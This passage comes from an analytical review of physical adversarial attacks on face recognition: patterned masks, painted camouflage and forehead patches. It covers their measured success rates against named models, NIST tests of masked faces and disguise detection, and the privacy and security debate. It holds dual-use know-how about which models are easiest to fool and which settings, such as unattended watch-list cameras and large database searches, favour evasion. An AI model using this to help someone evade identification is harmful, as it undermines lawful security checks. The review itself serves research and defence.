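The Moscow test used a pattern made for each person and showed it on a phone, so it did not replicate the fabric mask, for which Zolfi and colleagues designed one pattern for all wearers. A phone is flat and covers less of the face than a mask, but its screen avoids the colour errors of fabric printing. The fabric mask might therefore do better or worse than 28% against this camera.

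The test also had only five volunteers, each contributing a fifth of the trials, so two people whose faces happened to suit the new method could account for the whole gap between 28% and 56%. The team reports that the camera still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, but gives no figures. The test does show that patterns computed on published models can sometimes fool a commercial product. The team reported its findings to the camera's manufacturer.

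### One painted pattern and ten models

*Adversarial Camouflage*, also from March 2026, describes a larger test at the University of Luxembourg. The researchers painted coloured stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people, using the same patterns for everyone. They took 1,120 photographs in five head positions and at two distances, then measured how often each of ten models recognised two photographs as the same person.

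The table gives these rates for eight of the models. The last column is from an earlier simulation, in which the team used an image generator to add the chevrons to photographs of other people.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Adversarial chevrons | Chevrons, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
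| ResNet, 18 layers | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| ResNet, 100 layers | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 48.7% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 44.2% |
| Mean of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

The other two models, both trained on synthetic faces, recognised 78.7% and 68.0% of the pairs with chevrons.

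The chevrons had much less effect on real faces than in the simulation. Even TransFace, the model the team had used to compute them, still recognised 90.7% of the pairs. The simulation also poorly predicted which models would resist. The 100-layer ResNet was the third most affected of the ten in the simulation but the second least affected on painted faces. Model size doesn't explain resistance either, because the 18-layer ResNet did better than the 50-layer one.

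The Luxembourg team's mean of 80.2% is far above the 1.22% of frames in which the system recognised people in the makeup trial, but the two tests used different makeup and different tasks. The makeup designer had worked on each face separately and kept adding makeup until a model failed, whereas the Luxembourg team used one pattern for everybody. The Luxembourg models compared pairs of photographs, with thresholds that the team had tuned that day on unpainted faces, while the corridor system had to match moving people against a watch list.

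Image quality probably matters most. In the mask study, bare faces scored about 0.68 on photographs and 0.52 in the corridor, and the threshold for a match was 0.38. A disguise that lowered similarity by 0.2 would leave a typical photograph at 0.48, still a match, but would put a typical corridor frame at 0.32, below the threshold. The Luxembourg measurements fit this explanation, because the paint moved typical similarity scores well towards the threshold but often not past it.

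For the same reason, the team suggests that searches of very large databases may be easier to evade. To limit itself to one false match when comparing a stranger with a billion people, a system needs a false acceptance rate of one in a billion, which requires a much higher similarity threshold. A small drop in similarity could then prevent a correct match. The team gives India's national identity system, Aadhaar, as an example, but did not test a search of this kind.

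Several participants also told the team that they couldn't unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing the paint. The team suggested that Face ID may use a strict matching threshold. But Face ID also relies on infrared depth measurements, which the ten models did not use, so the paint may have interfered with it in some other way.

### A forehead patch

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a printed grey patch on the foreheads of ten people. They had designed it using only the similarity scores that an ArcFace model returned. The participants walked towards a camera indoors and outdoors, and the researchers counted the frames in which a model mistook them for someone in a public photo collection.

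ArcFace made this mistake in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the collection. FaceNet, which was not used in the design, made it in 92% to 99%.

FaceNet seems to be an easy model to fool, so this result may not reflect unusually good transfer. On photographs, the researchers also pasted a stranger's forehead over the participant's, which defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of cases and ArcFace in only 5.7%. The computed patch defeated FaceNet in 86.4% and ArcFace in 80.7%. Optimisation therefore accounted for nearly all of the patch's effect on ArcFace but only a minority of its effect on FaceNet. The trial with people had no such comparison, and the researchers don't report how often the models misidentified the participants without a patch.

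These results make the makeup study's transfer more impressive, because it went from FaceNet, the easier model, to ArcFace, the harder one.

The patch would probably be less useful against a watch list than its success rate suggests. ArcFace still picked the right person in roughly 28% to 37% of frames. In the mask trial, a recognition rate of 28% was enough for the system to identify 25 of 30 people. The measures differ because a watch-list system also requires the score to exceed a threshold, but such a system could still identify most people wearing the patch. Kaznacheev and colleagues also concede that people would probably notice the patch.

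Few studies have tested physical attacks on complete systems in everyday conditions. Wang and colleagues cite four, compared with 26 that tested physical attacks in controlled laboratory settings. They also observe that researchers tend to attack older, well-known models.

### Official tests of masked faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests of commercial algorithms, though its mask tests do not include adversarial patterns. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) drew plain masks on border-crossing photographs and compared them with bare-faced photographs from the same people's applications. They tested 152 algorithms on 6.2 million images. At a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of bare faces and 5% of faces in the largest masks. Some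 algorithms that did well on bare faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

Developers have since closed most of this gap. Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests, reports in *FRTE Face Masks Effects* that the best algorithm in December 2023 failed on 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of bare ones. The false acceptance rate was also ten times stricter, at one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* shows that NIST was still publishing results for new face verification algorithms in March 2026, so the best current figures may be lower.

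An ordinary mask is therefore a poor disguise against the best algorithms, at least when a person faces the camera. It is less clear what this means for a mask with an adversarial pattern. Ngan and colleagues outline a system that first checks whether a person is wearing a mask and, if so, computes the embedding only from the area around the eyes. This system would ignore the print, much as mask substitution does.

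This only works if the system detects the mask. The adversarial pattern looks like the lower half of a face, so a mask detector might take it for a bare mouth and chin and pass the whole image to the recognition model. NIST's 2020 test doesn't show whether this happens because all its masks were a single colour.

### Detecting that someone is wearing a disguise

An operator can also run a separate check for whether a face shown to the camera has been faked or disguised, which is called presentation attack detection. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms for this check, 27 of which could check for attempts to evade recognition. The images showed nine types of attack, including silicone masks, printed photographs and protective face masks.

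The best algorithms detected protective masks in all 1,209 images while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary faces. Some of these masks had patterns, but none showed facial features, so the test again leaves out the kind of print that Zolfi and colleagues used. The algorithms also detected masks in general, not adversarial ones specifically. Such detection is useful at a gate where masks are banned, but where they are allowed, the system would flag everyone wearing one.

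Other disguises were much harder to detect. For one type, even the best algorithm missed 62% of the images at the same false alarm rate. When algorithms were set to miss only 1%, even the best one flagged 19.1% of ordinary faces. NIST named only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well, so it isn't public whether makeup was among the unnamed types.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a burden in a busy place, because if 10,000 people passed a camera in a day, the system would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The people in NIST's images were also cooperative and roughly centred, which makes detection easier than it would be in a corridor. NIST tested only software that works on ordinary colour images, and infrared or depth sensors might detect more. However, Wei and colleagues describe 3D-printed face coverings that got past four commercial fake-face detection services,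 two mobile systems and two access control systems.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also addresses such attacks. It classes remote biometric identification, such as matching passers-by against a watch list, as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. This wording fits both the mask and the makeup, but the article sets no success rate that systems must achieve. The high-risk list excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone's face lock. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

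### Where dodging is useful

Dodging is most useful at an unattended camera that compares passers-by with a watch list. When recognition fails there, the system raises no alert, so nobody asks the person to try again or takes a closer look. Both of the group's trials imitated this setting.

At a border gate or staffed checkpoint, a failed match works against the wearer, because an officer usually steps in when the system can't confirm the identity a traveller has claimed. Neither disguise helps at that point, because the mask has to come off and the makeup doesn't fool people. A disguise might still help someone avoid recognition by a separate watch-list camera on the way to the desk.

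Dodging face recognition on a phone or a door only locks the user out. The Moscow test used the kind of camera that controls access, and the Face ID reports also concern unlocking. Both are evidence that recognition can fail, but the people involved gained nothing from the failure. To open another person's phone, someone would have to impersonate that person.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes how authorities use face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport or driving licence under another name. Such an applicant wants the system to miss their earlier photograph. A mask would not help, because the new photograph has to show the whole face, but everyday makeup might be allowed.

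The evidence on whether makeup would work here is mixed. Application photographs are usually sharp and well lit, and most of the models in the Luxembourg test still recognised painted faces in good photographs. But the search may cover a whole country's records, which requires a high threshold and so makes a match easier to avoid. An experiment with natural makeup and a large database would be more informative about this risk than another corridor trial.

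### A security threat and a privacy tool

Researchers disagree about whether these disguises are mainly a danger or a protection. Wang and colleagues treat them as a threat to systems already used in finance and public safety. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that failing to detect attacks at automated border controls could be a serious security risk. They consider studying attacks worthwhile because engineers can retrain a model on the altered images, although a model trained against one attack often remains vulnerable to others.

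Wei and colleagues list the adversarial mask among methods for protecting privacy, alongside blurring faces in video. Unlike with blurring, mask wearers don't have to rely on the camera's owner to remove anything afterwards. But Wei and colleagues define a protected face as one that neither people nor software can recognise, so natural makeup doesn't qualify, because people can still recognise the wearer. They also point out that a disguise can attract suspicion or break the law, and that researchers lack good measures of these social drawbacks.

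Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, draw an ethical distinction between impersonating a chosen person and dodging recognition. They study makeup added digitally to photographs before people post them online, but their argument also applies to makeup worn on the face. An impersonator could commit a crime and leave the chosen person as the suspect. Someone who dodges recognition can't choose whom the system mistakes them for, so they can't deliberately frame anyone. This makes dodging less open to abuse, but that doesn't help an operator who is looking for a dangerous person.

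The Luxembourg team, whose work the country's army funded, had protests and public parades in mind. They argue in *Adversarial Camouflage* that the potential for misuse is small because criminals could hide their identity more easily and effectively by covering their faces. The argument is convincing for a full covering, but less so for an ordinary face mask, since the best algorithms in NIST's tests can now match almost all masked faces. The team presents the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive and does not promise complete anonymity.

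A disguise that works only some of the time may still be worth wearing for that more modest aim. If thousands of demonstrators wore one and a camera missed a fifth of them, the operator's list of who attended would have large gaps. A fugitive, by contrast, can be exposed by a single identification. However, demonstrators face a risk that didn't arise in the live trials, because an operator can keep the footage. A later model may recognize people whom the current one misses, and police can run the recording through several models or show it to someone who knows the people in it.
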